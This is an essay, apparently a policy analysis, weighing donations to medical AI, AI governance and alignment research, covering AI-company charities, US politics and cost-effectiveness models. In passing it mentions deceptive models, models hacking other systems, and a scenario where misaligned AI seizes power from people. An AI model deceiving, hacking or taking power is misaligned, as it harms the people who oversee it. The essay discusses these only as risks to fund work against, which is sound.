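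The foundation's plans for model safety are much vaguer. Taylor lists it under AI resilience, alongside children's use of AI and biosecurity, and promises to support independent testing, industry standards and basic research, but gives no budget for any of these. The $25 billion could therefore include a lot of money for alignment research or hardly any. The two grants from 2024 made up about a quarter of that year's giving, but the total was only $7.6 million, so that share is a poor guide to how a charity with $167 billion will spend its money.

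Besides making grants, the foundation can influence safety through OpenAI's board, which it has the power to appoint (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted by WTOP News, argues that whether OpenAI's products serve humanity matters as much as what the nonprofit does with the wealth they create. A board that insisted on better testing before release might do more for safety than any grant programme.

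That would put the foundation in an awkward position, because its wealth is almost entirely its stake in OpenAI. If a delay reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the foundation would lose about $17 billion, or 17 times the grants it approved in those eight months.

### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledge

Anthropic's charitable plans are similar in size, but the company has made less information about them public. In October 2026 it said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders agreed. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced its stock market listing at $83 a share. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) puts the company's value at that price at $1.5 trillion, so the fund's shares would be worth $75 billion.

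Anthropic's board can add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline, which Anthropic had not disclosed when it announced the fund. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion and the company reached $2.25 trillion, the fund could own 7% of it, worth about $158 billion. If the company's value instead fell by half, to $750 billion, the fund's original 5% would be worth $37.5 billion.

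Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their equity, which KSL values at $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic has also matched employees' share donations, and Olson reports that it gave three shares for each one early employees donated. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* puts the fund, the founders' pledge and the matching programme together at about 20% of the company, or $300 billion at the listing price. Subtracting the fund and the founders' pledge leaves more than $110 billion for the matching programme.

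These values are on paper. Anthropic and a few existing stockholders offered 980 million shares, worth about $81 billion, in the listing. To sell its 5%, the fund would have to find buyers for almost as many more. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring.

The company's description of the fund puts few limits on what its donations and direct payments can be for. The only specific example it gives is the disruption that AI may cause to workers, and the company thinks the $200 million it has already committed to that problem may not be enough. Alignment and biomedical research will stay mainly inside the company, so one of the world's largest new charitable funds could spend most of its money on something other than the three priorities.

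Anthropic set up the fund as a limited liability company that it owns. Unlike a private foundation, the fund won't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or file public tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, told The New Indian Express that decisions will stay with the company and transparency will be voluntary. Anthropic says it will report on the fund's activities and publish more about how the fund will run. Until it does, other donors can't plan around the fund with much confidence.

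The employees' donations may matter more for alignment research than the fund does. Many Anthropic staff have close ties to effective altruism, whose supporters favour AI safety as well as global health. If a tenth of the matching programme's money went to AI safety, the field would receive about $11 billion, more than Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014. A donor who chooses alignment research because it received little money in 2024 may find it better funded by the time a new project starts.

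### Whether to give away tens of billions a year

With $167 billion in assets, the OpenAI Foundation could afford to give much more than its current $1 billion a year, which is about 0.6% of those assets. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% a year. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, but the same rate would mean more than $8 billion a year. Giving away $20 billion would use 12% of its assets.

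Spending that much makes the most sense for someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years or wants to help patients who are ill now. Keeping the shares is also risky, because the foundation could lose more in one bad year for OpenAI than it would give away in a decade of generous grants.

Some donors are already giving faster. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion in July, partly because it expects much more money for such work in future. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said it wanted to spend faster in response to the new wealth. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that intended giving could rise by at least $37 billion a year because of the value of leading American AI companies. But donors may not give what they intend to. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives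 have "actually managed to empty the safe".

Finding enough good projects is difficult too. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches funders with scientific projects, says that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes a $50 million programme for 163 community groups, an average of about $307,000 each. The foundation would have to make about 65,000 grants of that size a year to give away $20 billion. It would need only 500 if each were $40 million, like the North Carolina grant, but few organisations outside universities, hospitals and governments can use that much well.

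Even giving away cash takes preparation. The charity GiveDirectly sends money straight to poor households, which need a mobile phone to receive it, so it offers them phones. It has spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth, and this year it raised investment for a supply chain that can deliver many more phones. If a programme this simple can run short of phones, one that needs experienced alignment researchers will probably reach its limits much sooner.

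Global health could absorb another $20 billion a year without changing beyond recognition, because that would add only about 7% to the $300 billion the world already spends. The same sum would change alignment research beyond recognition, since at $300,000 per researcher it would pay for about 67,000 people. For comparison, Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for its pilot. A target of tens of billions a year is therefore plausible for a foundation that funds health care, but absurd for one that funds only alignment research.

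The AI resilience programme combines biosecurity and model safety, but air filters are much easier to buy than good research on deceptive models. If the foundation told its staff to spend several billion dollars quickly, most of it would probably go on things like filters. That might be money well spent, but it wouldn't show that the foundation considered alignment less important.

### Shortages of researchers and grantmakers

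Suppose the world has 1,000 able alignment researchers, each earning $300,000, and donors add $150 million to their field. If nobody else can do the work, pay rises by half and the amount of research stays the same. If half of the new money is used to hire 250 equally good people from other fields, research grows by 25% while spending grows by 50%. The average dollar still pays for useful work, but each new dollar adds much less.

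Training more researchers would help but takes years, and automated researchers may help sooner. At the prices in Anthropic's study, $1 million would pay for about 1,000 two-day runs by teams of five agents, not counting the cost of the computers that train the models. More money for computing could produce more of this research without many new hires, though it would help less with problems that a computer can't score.

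Anthropic's listing might ease the shortage a little. Charities can rarely match what AI companies pay, but an engineer who has just become a millionaire may accept a lower salary. But some of the people best qualified to check AI companies now own shares in one, so a charity that hired them as independent evaluators would need to deal with that conflict of interest.

Grantmakers are another limit, because they have to tell useful research from research that only sounds useful. This is especially hard in a field without trials like Penda's. Jacob Trefethen oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving before he joined the OpenAI Foundation. Even with that experience, giving away $10 billion a year would be new to him.

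A sudden increase in money makes grantmakers' job harder. Wolfolds warns that nonprofits tend to change their programmes to suit funders, and that other causes can suffer when they do. A computer science department, for example, could easily rename an existing project "AI safety". If grantmakers didn't notice, spending on alignment research would appear to rise even though the research hadn't changed.

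### When a grant replaces other spending

A donation can also fail to add anything because somebody else would have paid. The amount of new work that a grant pays for is roughly

G × (1 − r) × a

where G is the size of the grant, r is the share that replaces money the project would have received anyway, and a is the share of the rest that pays for extra work and not for higher prices or salaries.

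Suppose a $10 million grant for alignment research has an r of 60%, because an AI company would have paid for much of the same work, and an a of 50%, because researchers are scarce. It would pay for $2 million of new work. A $10 million grant for an open medical dataset might have an r of 10% and an a of 90%, and would pay for $8.1 million. The alignment grant would then be the better choice only if each dollar of new work did about four times as much good. These percentages are invented, but a donor could roughly estimate the real ones by asking what would happen to the project without the grant and whom it would hire.

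When a grant pays for work that someone else would have funded, that funder can spend the money on something else. If a donor pays for tests that OpenAI had planned to run itself, OpenAI can spend the savings on building more capable models, and the grant might make things worse. If the donor instead pays for a project that Coefficient Giving was about to support, Coefficient can fund its next choice, so the donor has in effect paid for that one, which may still be very good.

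Grants can also attract private money. A drug company won't pay for a dataset that its rivals can use, but once the data exist, it may pay to train better models on them. Mahajan and Trefethen chose health data partly because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to create some valuable datasets. This gap is a better argument for a medical grant than the general importance of health, since markets already pay generously for medicines that patients in rich countries can buy.

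The nearest equivalent in alignment research is probably independent testing. AI companies could easily afford to hire outside evaluators, and some already do. A donor who pays the evaluators instead may not add any tests, but the results will be much easier to trust if the evaluators don't depend on the company's fees.

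## What politics and law allow

Politics affects how tractable all three priorities are, because each needs other people's permission. A donor can pay lawyers to draft an AI law, but only a legislature can pass it. A hospital will rarely buy a diagnostic tool that no insurer pays for, and an independent researcher can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives her access, voluntarily or because a law requires it.

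The prospects for AI governance in the United States improved a good deal during 2026. A strong federal law still looked unlikely to pass soon, but states, congressional committees and federal agencies could act without one.

### Federal law and the states

Much of the federal argument has been about preemption, the use of federal law to override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

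The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president can't abolish state laws by decree. But pressure can lead a state to change its laws before any court has ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026 while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Musk's xAI were pending. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the change, since Colorado's legislators had already delayed the original law once.

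The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

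In November Trahan proposed turning this ceiling into a floor, so that a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the start of December. The outcome matters to anyone who funds work on state laws, because a group that wins strict audit rules in one state would keep them under a federal floor but might have to start again in Washington under a ceiling.

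Technology companies want one national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, cites laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do it. His group estimates that federal preemption of state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which the group's economist assumes would follow. Without that revenue, the saving would be about $39 billion.

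Many state Republicans also oppose broad preemption. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to the three-year version because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and let states deal with fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. In November, the National Governors Association asked Congress for a similar division, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

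### The White House accord

The Trump administration has preferred promises to laws. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the work.

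The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or standard testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and an easy test. But the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

On 3 December the White House and the companies added deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. These dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its commitments, though the accord has no penalty for breaking them.

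The accord could also help alignment research by creating work for independent evaluators. But if six companies need auditors within a month, they will compete for the few people who can do the job well, and some may settle for an accounting firm that only works through a checklist.

### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. To override a veto by Trump, they would need two thirds of both houses. If everyone votes, that is 290 representatives and 67 senators, which leaves them about 31 short in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

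Trump has said that he opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, so he may well veto a bill to regulate it. For the next two years, a federal law will probably have to be mild enough for him to sign.

Investigations are much easier because, from January, Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's consent, and several have promised to. A researcher who can tell a committee what to ask an AI company may be more useful in 2027 than one who drafts an ambitious bill. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments, so states may act first.

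Groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation spent heavily on the midterm elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which wants stricter rules and received money from Anthropic and Amodei, spent more than $63 million. Ten of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation and received money from the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million. It won 41 of its 48 races, with two others still undecided when the article was published.

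Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that groups funded by crypto and AI companies had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races they spent money on that had been called by the morning after the election. But crypto money makes up most of her $250 million total, and Democrats did well almost everywhere, so the losses are weak evidence about AI alone.

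The clearest contest between the two groups was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future.

Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee their support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Political spending is probably more effective at blocking laws than at passing them, since opponents need to stop a bill at only one stage. Donors who want stronger laws therefore need to outspend their opponents.

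### What the public wants

In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. 56% said "AI and data centers" were "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice of candidate, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

That question combines two different subjects. A voter worried about her electricity bill and one worried about human extinction could both have answered "crucial". Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres on the same day, which suggests that a good part of the anger was about local concerns. Politicians can reasonably conclude that voters want them to do something about AI, but they can't tell from the poll whether that means auditing frontier models or stopping a building project.

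*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults from August 2024. In the survey, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. The survey also found that 44% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years.

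People are warier of AI when they are the patient. In December 2022 Pew asked 11,004 adults how they would feel if their own health care provider relied on AI to do things like diagnose disease and recommend treatments. Sixty percent said they would be uncomfortable, and 39% said they would be comfortable. Yet 65% said they would want AI used in their own screening for skin cancer. Views may have changed since, because ChatGPT had been released only weeks before the survey.

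The difference between the last two answers suggests that a narrow screening tool will meet less resistance than a general AI doctor. None of these polls included a choice between medical AI and regulation, and many people would want both. Ben McAdams, a Democrat elected in Utah with Leading the Future's help, said AI "could potentially cure cancer, but it could also destroy our kids."

### Why incidents open windows

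Laws often change in bursts. The political scientist John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), argued that this happens when people recognise a problem at the same time as a solution is ready and the politics are favourable. He called such a moment a policy window. An incident can make people recognise a problem overnight, but somebody still needs to have a solution ready, and a hostile president may still reject it.

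The Nvidia scandal of autumn 2026 led the American government to act within weeks. On 29 October the New York Times reported that American officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive. China called the accusations groundless. Investigators already suspected Megaspeed of helping to get restricted AI chips to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent such chips in overseas data centres, and a week later it put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist.

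The timing doesn't prove that the scandal caused the rule, but law and politics already allowed one. The Commerce Department had the power to restrict chip exports, and members of both parties had wanted tighter controls for some time.

The July attack on Hugging Face was much closer to what people in AI safety fear, but it had not led to a federal law by early December. Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act within days of the attack becoming public, but they had been circulating a draft since June. The accord asks companies to prevent their models from hacking other systems, probably in response to incidents like this one. A binding rule on model testing would have required a new law, and Congress was still arguing about preemption.

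The contrast suggests that governance funders should look for measures that an agency can adopt under its existing powers. Suppose a group can prepare such a rule for $2 million. If there is a 20% chance of a suitable incident in the next two years, and a 10% chance that officials would then adopt the rule only because it was ready, the grant has a 2% chance of success. The expected cost is therefore $100 million per rule adopted, which is worth paying if the rule prevents $500 million of damage but not if it only adds paperwork.

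A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members from both parties, plans to assess the causes of AI failures quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. Its advice could also help prevent bad laws. After a death caused by a medical chatbot, for instance, a frightened legislature might otherwise ban useful clinical tools along with dangerous ones.

### Talks between the United States and China

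In September the US and China held a dialogue on AI within their trade talks for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping then agreed to set up the hotline for AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

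In November Trump and Xi went further, according to Bessent, who said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The first promise would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the start of a war. The agreement was not in any written statement from the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out, so there is no text to settle which one the leaders meant.

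A treaty that limits the pace of AI development still seems far off. The United States tightened its chip restrictions in the same week as the November meeting, and Bessent called a technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Exchanging test methods looks more achievable because neither country has to give up an advantage. It also gives alignment researchers a practical role, because good tests have to be developed before governments can exchange them.

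### Approval, payment and patient data

Medical AI faces less political opposition but more routine obstacles. In the United States, software that diagnoses or treats disease generally counts as a medical device, so the FDA regulates it. Most developers get permission by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This is faster than a large trial, but it lets hospitals buy authorised tools that nobody has shown to improve patients' health.

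Some software that only advises clinicians is exempt from FDA device rules if they can check the basis of its recommendations. This exemption favours tools that explain their reasoning, though a busy doctor may not read the explanation. Developers also need to update their products, and since 2022 the law has let the FDA approve specified changes in advance. This suits a planned improvement to software that reads mammograms much better than replacing one general model with another.

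Approval to sell a medical AI tool doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for it. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist interpreting the images, but American doctors got a dedicated billing code for this kind of test only in January 2021. A fee for each use also rewards clinics for using a tool often, whether or not it helps, but tools that prevent unnecessary visits can reduce the income of the clinics that buy them.

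Access to patient data depends on public trust as well as law. American hospitals can share records without patients' consent if they remove 18 kinds of identifying detail, or if an expert finds the risk of identification very small. Identifying details are fairly easy to remove from a table of blood tests but much harder to remove from a doctor's notes. England's National Health Service abandoned care.data, a programme to pool family doctors' records, in 2016 after patients and doctors objected to how it would share the records. A donor who funds a health dataset may therefore need to put as much effort into consent as into computing.

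Preemption would do little to simplify the rules for hospitals. The FRONTIER Act leaves states free to regulate organisations that use AI rather than develop it, so a hospital chain could still face different rules in every state.

### Access to models for alignment research

Alignment researchers rarely need a legislature's approval. Outsiders can experiment freely on open models, but they need the developer's permission to study the most capable unreleased systems, and the developer can also decide how long they have access and what they publish. Researchers who depend on that permission have a reason to soften critical findings.

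Government institutes can negotiate access from a stronger position, but a new government can change what they work on. The United States set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and asked it, among other things, to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that year and focused it on security and crime.

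Neither change ended government testing, and an institute that works on cyberattacks may still learn a lot about misaligned agents. But a five-year research plan that relies on one institute is risky. A funder can reduce the risk by supporting some work on open models and some at independent organisations with access to several companies. A law that gave approved researchers a right of access would help more, so alignment researchers have their own reason to care about governance.

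### What charities may pay for

American tax law treats lobbying differently from research. A private foundation that spends money on lobbying owes a tax that starts at 20% of the amount. Public charities may do some lobbying, but those that choose the law's clearest spending test can spend at most $1 million a year on it, however large they are. For a charity that gives away $1 billion a year, that is equal to 0.1% of its giving. Neither private foundations nor public charities may support or oppose candidates for office.

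These limits need not push charitable money towards medicine whatever its merits, because they apply to attempts to influence legislation, which is only a small part of governance work. A foundation's lawyers will worry less about a cancer dataset than about an AI bill, but most of what Dafoe recommends is allowed. A foundation can pay for impartial research on audits, train future advisers, and support lawsuits or comments on rules that agencies propose. For example, EPIC was not lobbying under these limits when it sent the Federal Trade Commission its objections to a proposed statement on preemption.

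The inference also fails for alignment research. Charities can fund it as freely as medicine, so limits on lobbying can't explain why a foundation would give much more to health than to alignment. Those limits also affect medicine, because a foundation can't freely lobby Congress to make Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, pay for a useful tool.

The limits make political work more expensive. Suppose a donor saves 35 cents in tax for each dollar she gives to a charity and nothing for a dollar given to a lobbying group. The charitable dollar costs her 65 cents, so the lobbying dollar has to do about 1.5 times as much good to match it. That could decide a close comparison, but it is small compared with the differences between good and bad projects in any of the three fields.

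The limits on foundations don't apply to Anthropic's fund, because it is a company. Anthropic's promise not to spend the fund's equity on lobbying or political giving, which The New Indian Express reports, is therefore voluntary. Anthropic can still pay for both with its other money, as its support for Public First shows.

Money already in a foundation can pay for the research behind a law and for experts to explain it, but for very little of the campaign to pass it. Donors willing to give up the tax deduction can fund that campaign, and they may do more good there than by adding to research that foundations can already support.

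## A worked comparison of the three

To rank medical deployment, governance and alignment research, a donor needs to estimate how much good an extra dollar would do in each. The standard formula multiplies scale, tractability and neglectedness. Pablo (2022), on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the version with exact definitions to Owen Cotton-Barratt, who developed it in 2014:

- scale = good done / % of the problem solved
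- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the three ratios cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", leaving the good done per extra dollar.

Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year and the world spends $50 million a year fighting it. If 10% more spending would prevent 2% of the deaths, or 2,000, each 1% increase would save 200 people. An extra $1 million is a 2% increase, so it would save 400 people, at $2,500 each.

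80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale because problems differ so much in size. Two more points mean ten times as much, and users can add the scores instead of multiplying the factors. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when the totals differ by four points, a factor of 100, but regards a gap of three points or less as closer to a tie.

### Where the formula misleads

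Because the middle terms cancel, someone who already knows that $1 million would save 400 people doesn't need to look up how much the world spends on the disease. *Against neglectedness* makes this objection and adds that the formula breaks down for a problem nobody has worked on, since any increase from zero is an infinite percentage increase. 80,000 Hours splits the estimate into parts because the whole is hard to guess. That is reasonable, but it makes double counting easy. A donor might call a field tractable because nobody has tried the obvious ideas, then count the same fact again by giving the field extra credit for being neglected.

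Returns that come in jumps are harder to handle. If a vaccine costs $500 million to develop, the first $400 million saves nobody and the last $100 million seems to save everyone. *Against neglectedness* suggests using the average in such cases, so that each $100 million gets a fifth of the credit. This works only if somebody supplies the rest of the money. Otherwise the first $100 million may be wasted.

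Laws are similar, because a bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate fails with 58 supporters just as it does with 40. Suppose a campaign will succeed once its total funding reaches a threshold, which is equally likely to be any amount between zero and $1 billion. Judged before any money is spent, each $100 million adds ten percentage points to the chance of success, from the first to the last.

Returns can even rise. *Neglectedness is overrated* argues that political causes often grow by attracting more support, since each new protester makes a demonstration harder to ignore. Feng describes a similar pattern in alternatives to meat, where advocates have helped secure more than $2 billion in public funding but the industry has not yet reached the point where it would grow quickly by itself. A donor who left because the field looked crowded might delay that point. The public alarm of 2026 could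 therefore be a reason to give more to AI governance, even though it also attracts other donors.

### What $100 million might buy

The health grant has the best data behind it. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates that its four recommended programmes saved a life for between $3,500 and $5,500 on average in 2022–2024. They provide malaria nets, preventive malaria medicine, vitamin A supplements, and cash for parents who have their babies vaccinated. At an illustrative $5,000 per life, $100 million would save 20,000 people.

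These programmes could probably use the money. Giving What We Can's *Finishing the fight* puts the shortfall for nets at about $200 million in 2026, and GiveWell recently made a single grant of $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

None of the four programmes depends on AI, so medical AI has to meet the same standard of $5,000 per life saved. Penda's advice tool may or may not meet it. The estimate from the tool's trial is $8 per treatment failure prevented, which is very uncertain and excludes the cost of software and coaching. At that price, the tool would match the malaria nets if about one in 600 of the failures it prevented would otherwise have killed the patient.

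With 8.2 billion people alive, work that reduces the risk of extinction saves as many lives in expectation as the health grant if it cuts the risk by

20,000 / 8,200,000,000 ≈ 2.4 in a million

This sounds tiny, but alignment research or governance might still not achieve it. A donor needs some estimate of what the money would change.

For alignment research, suppose AI poses a 1% risk of extinction. Solving 1% of that problem would save 820,000 people in expectation. Suppose the field spends $300 million a year, and doubling this for one year would solve 1% of the problem. Some of a $100 million grant could replace money from AI companies or raise salaries, so assume that only $20 million pays for new work. That is a 6.7% increase, which would solve 0.067% of the problem and save about 55,000 people in expectation.

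For governance, suppose the grant adds a 1% chance of a law that cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The expected number of lives saved is

0.01 × 0.001 × 8,200,000,000 = 82,000

| $100 million grant | Illustrative assumptions | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Health | $5,000 per life | 20,000 |
| Alignment research | 1% risk of extinction from AI; doubling a $300 million field for a year removes 1% of that risk; one fifth of the grant pays for new work | 55,000 |
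| Governance | 1% chance of winning a law; the law cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points | 82,000 |

Governance comes out about four times as good as health, but the two are close, since a fourfold difference is only a little over one point on 80,000 Hours' scale. The health figure also comes from programmes that have already saved lives, while the governance and alignment figures rest on invented numbers, any one of which could reasonably be changed tenfold.

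The example also counts only deaths. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a scenario in which a misaligned AI takes power away from people but conserves the species, as people have done with giant pandas. A law that prevented this would save no lives in the calculation, though most people would think it extremely valuable.

### Which assumptions change the ranking

Each row below changes one illustrative assumption and leaves the others alone.

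| Change | Health | Alignment research | Governance | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 55,000 | 82,000 | Governance |
| Health tool ten times better | 200,000 | 55,000 | 82,000 | Health |
| Health tool ten times worse | 2,000 | 55,000 | 82,000 | Governance |
| Risk from AI, and the law's effect on it, ten times smaller | 20,000 | 5,500 | 8,200 | Health |
| Even odds that dangerous AI arrives before the law | 20,000 | 55,000 | 41,000 | Alignment research |
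| 0.8% chance of a law that raises the risk by 0.1 points | 20,000 | 55,000 | 16,000 | Alignment research |
| Alignment work also adds 5 in a million to the risk | 20,000 | 14,000 | 82,000 | Governance |
| Ten future people count for each living person | 20,000 | 600,000 | 900,000 | Governance |

An exceptional medical project can be a better choice than an average project in a field that looks more important. A tool that saved a life for $500 would beat both kinds of safety work, and the estimates in Rethink Priorities' review differed by much more than a factor of ten.

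Moral views affect the result. A donor who counts only living people might care more about years of life saved than lives saved. A child saved from malaria might live another 60 years, compared with about 40 for the average person alive today. By that measure, the health grant saves 1.2 million years and the governance grant 3.3 million, so the governance grant's advantage falls from about four times to less than three.

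Counting future people has a much larger effect. If we count ten for each living person, governance still ranks first even when the health tool is ten times better.

If very advanced AI arrives soon, work that takes effect quickly has an advantage. The table assumes that alignment research would be ready before dangerous AI arrived and that the law might not be. The reverse is possible, since an agency can sometimes write a rule in weeks and basic research can take a decade. A short timeline also gives a donor less time to learn from mistakes. Bostrom's timing model addresses how long humanity should wait for superintelligence, but a donor mainly needs to know whether a particular grant will produce results in time.

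An AI that cured ageing would add about the same number of years to each life saved, whether by a bed net or a safety law. The comparison would then depend again on the number of lives saved, and governance would save about four times as many.

The possibility of harm deserves more attention than it usually gets. The governance grant falls behind the health grant once the chance of a harmful law reaches about three quarters of the chance of a good one. A harmful law could result if a campaign drew attention to AI risk and a legislature responded with a badly written bill. Health projects can also do harm, but a trial will often reveal it in time to stop the project.

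### Jones's estimates of what society should spend

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) considers spending by society as a whole in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US economic output per person. He compares this with COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

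His model has one person who divides income between consumption and safety. AI may kill everyone once, at the end of a fixed period, and spending during the period makes this less likely. The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where η is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the person should spend a little under 2% of income on safety.

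Jones's main calculation lets η and δ change as spending rises. It assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years, and that at most half of this risk is avoidable. It also assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. These assumptions imply spending 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade.

| Change to Jones's assumptions | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
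| None | 15.8% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as today's population | 29.5% |

The share falls when the danger is further away because people have more years in which to spend.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations in which he drew the uncertain values at random, with the risk anywhere from zero to 2%. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations, but zero in 33%, because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it. In the main calculation, the best choice at a risk of 0.1% would be to spend nothing. When he allowed risks of up to 10% in the simulations, the average best amount rose to 20.7% of GDP.

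In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on safety research, and suggested a tax on AI chips could fund it. He couldn't give an exact figure, but thought the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar conclusion. Even with risk estimates as low as those of the AI scientist Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic, they find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year. But they compare a risky future with one in which the payments remove the danger completely, so their figure is the most that safety could be worth. Jones tries to allow for spending that only partly works.

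Jones's estimate is weak on how much safety the money would buy. Nobody has measured how much spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk from AI, and he tries almost every value from no reduction to nearly complete elimination. Alignment research also couldn't absorb $310 billion next year, since donors already struggle to find enough capable people for far less. His results support a large increase in spending if there are effective ways to spend the money.

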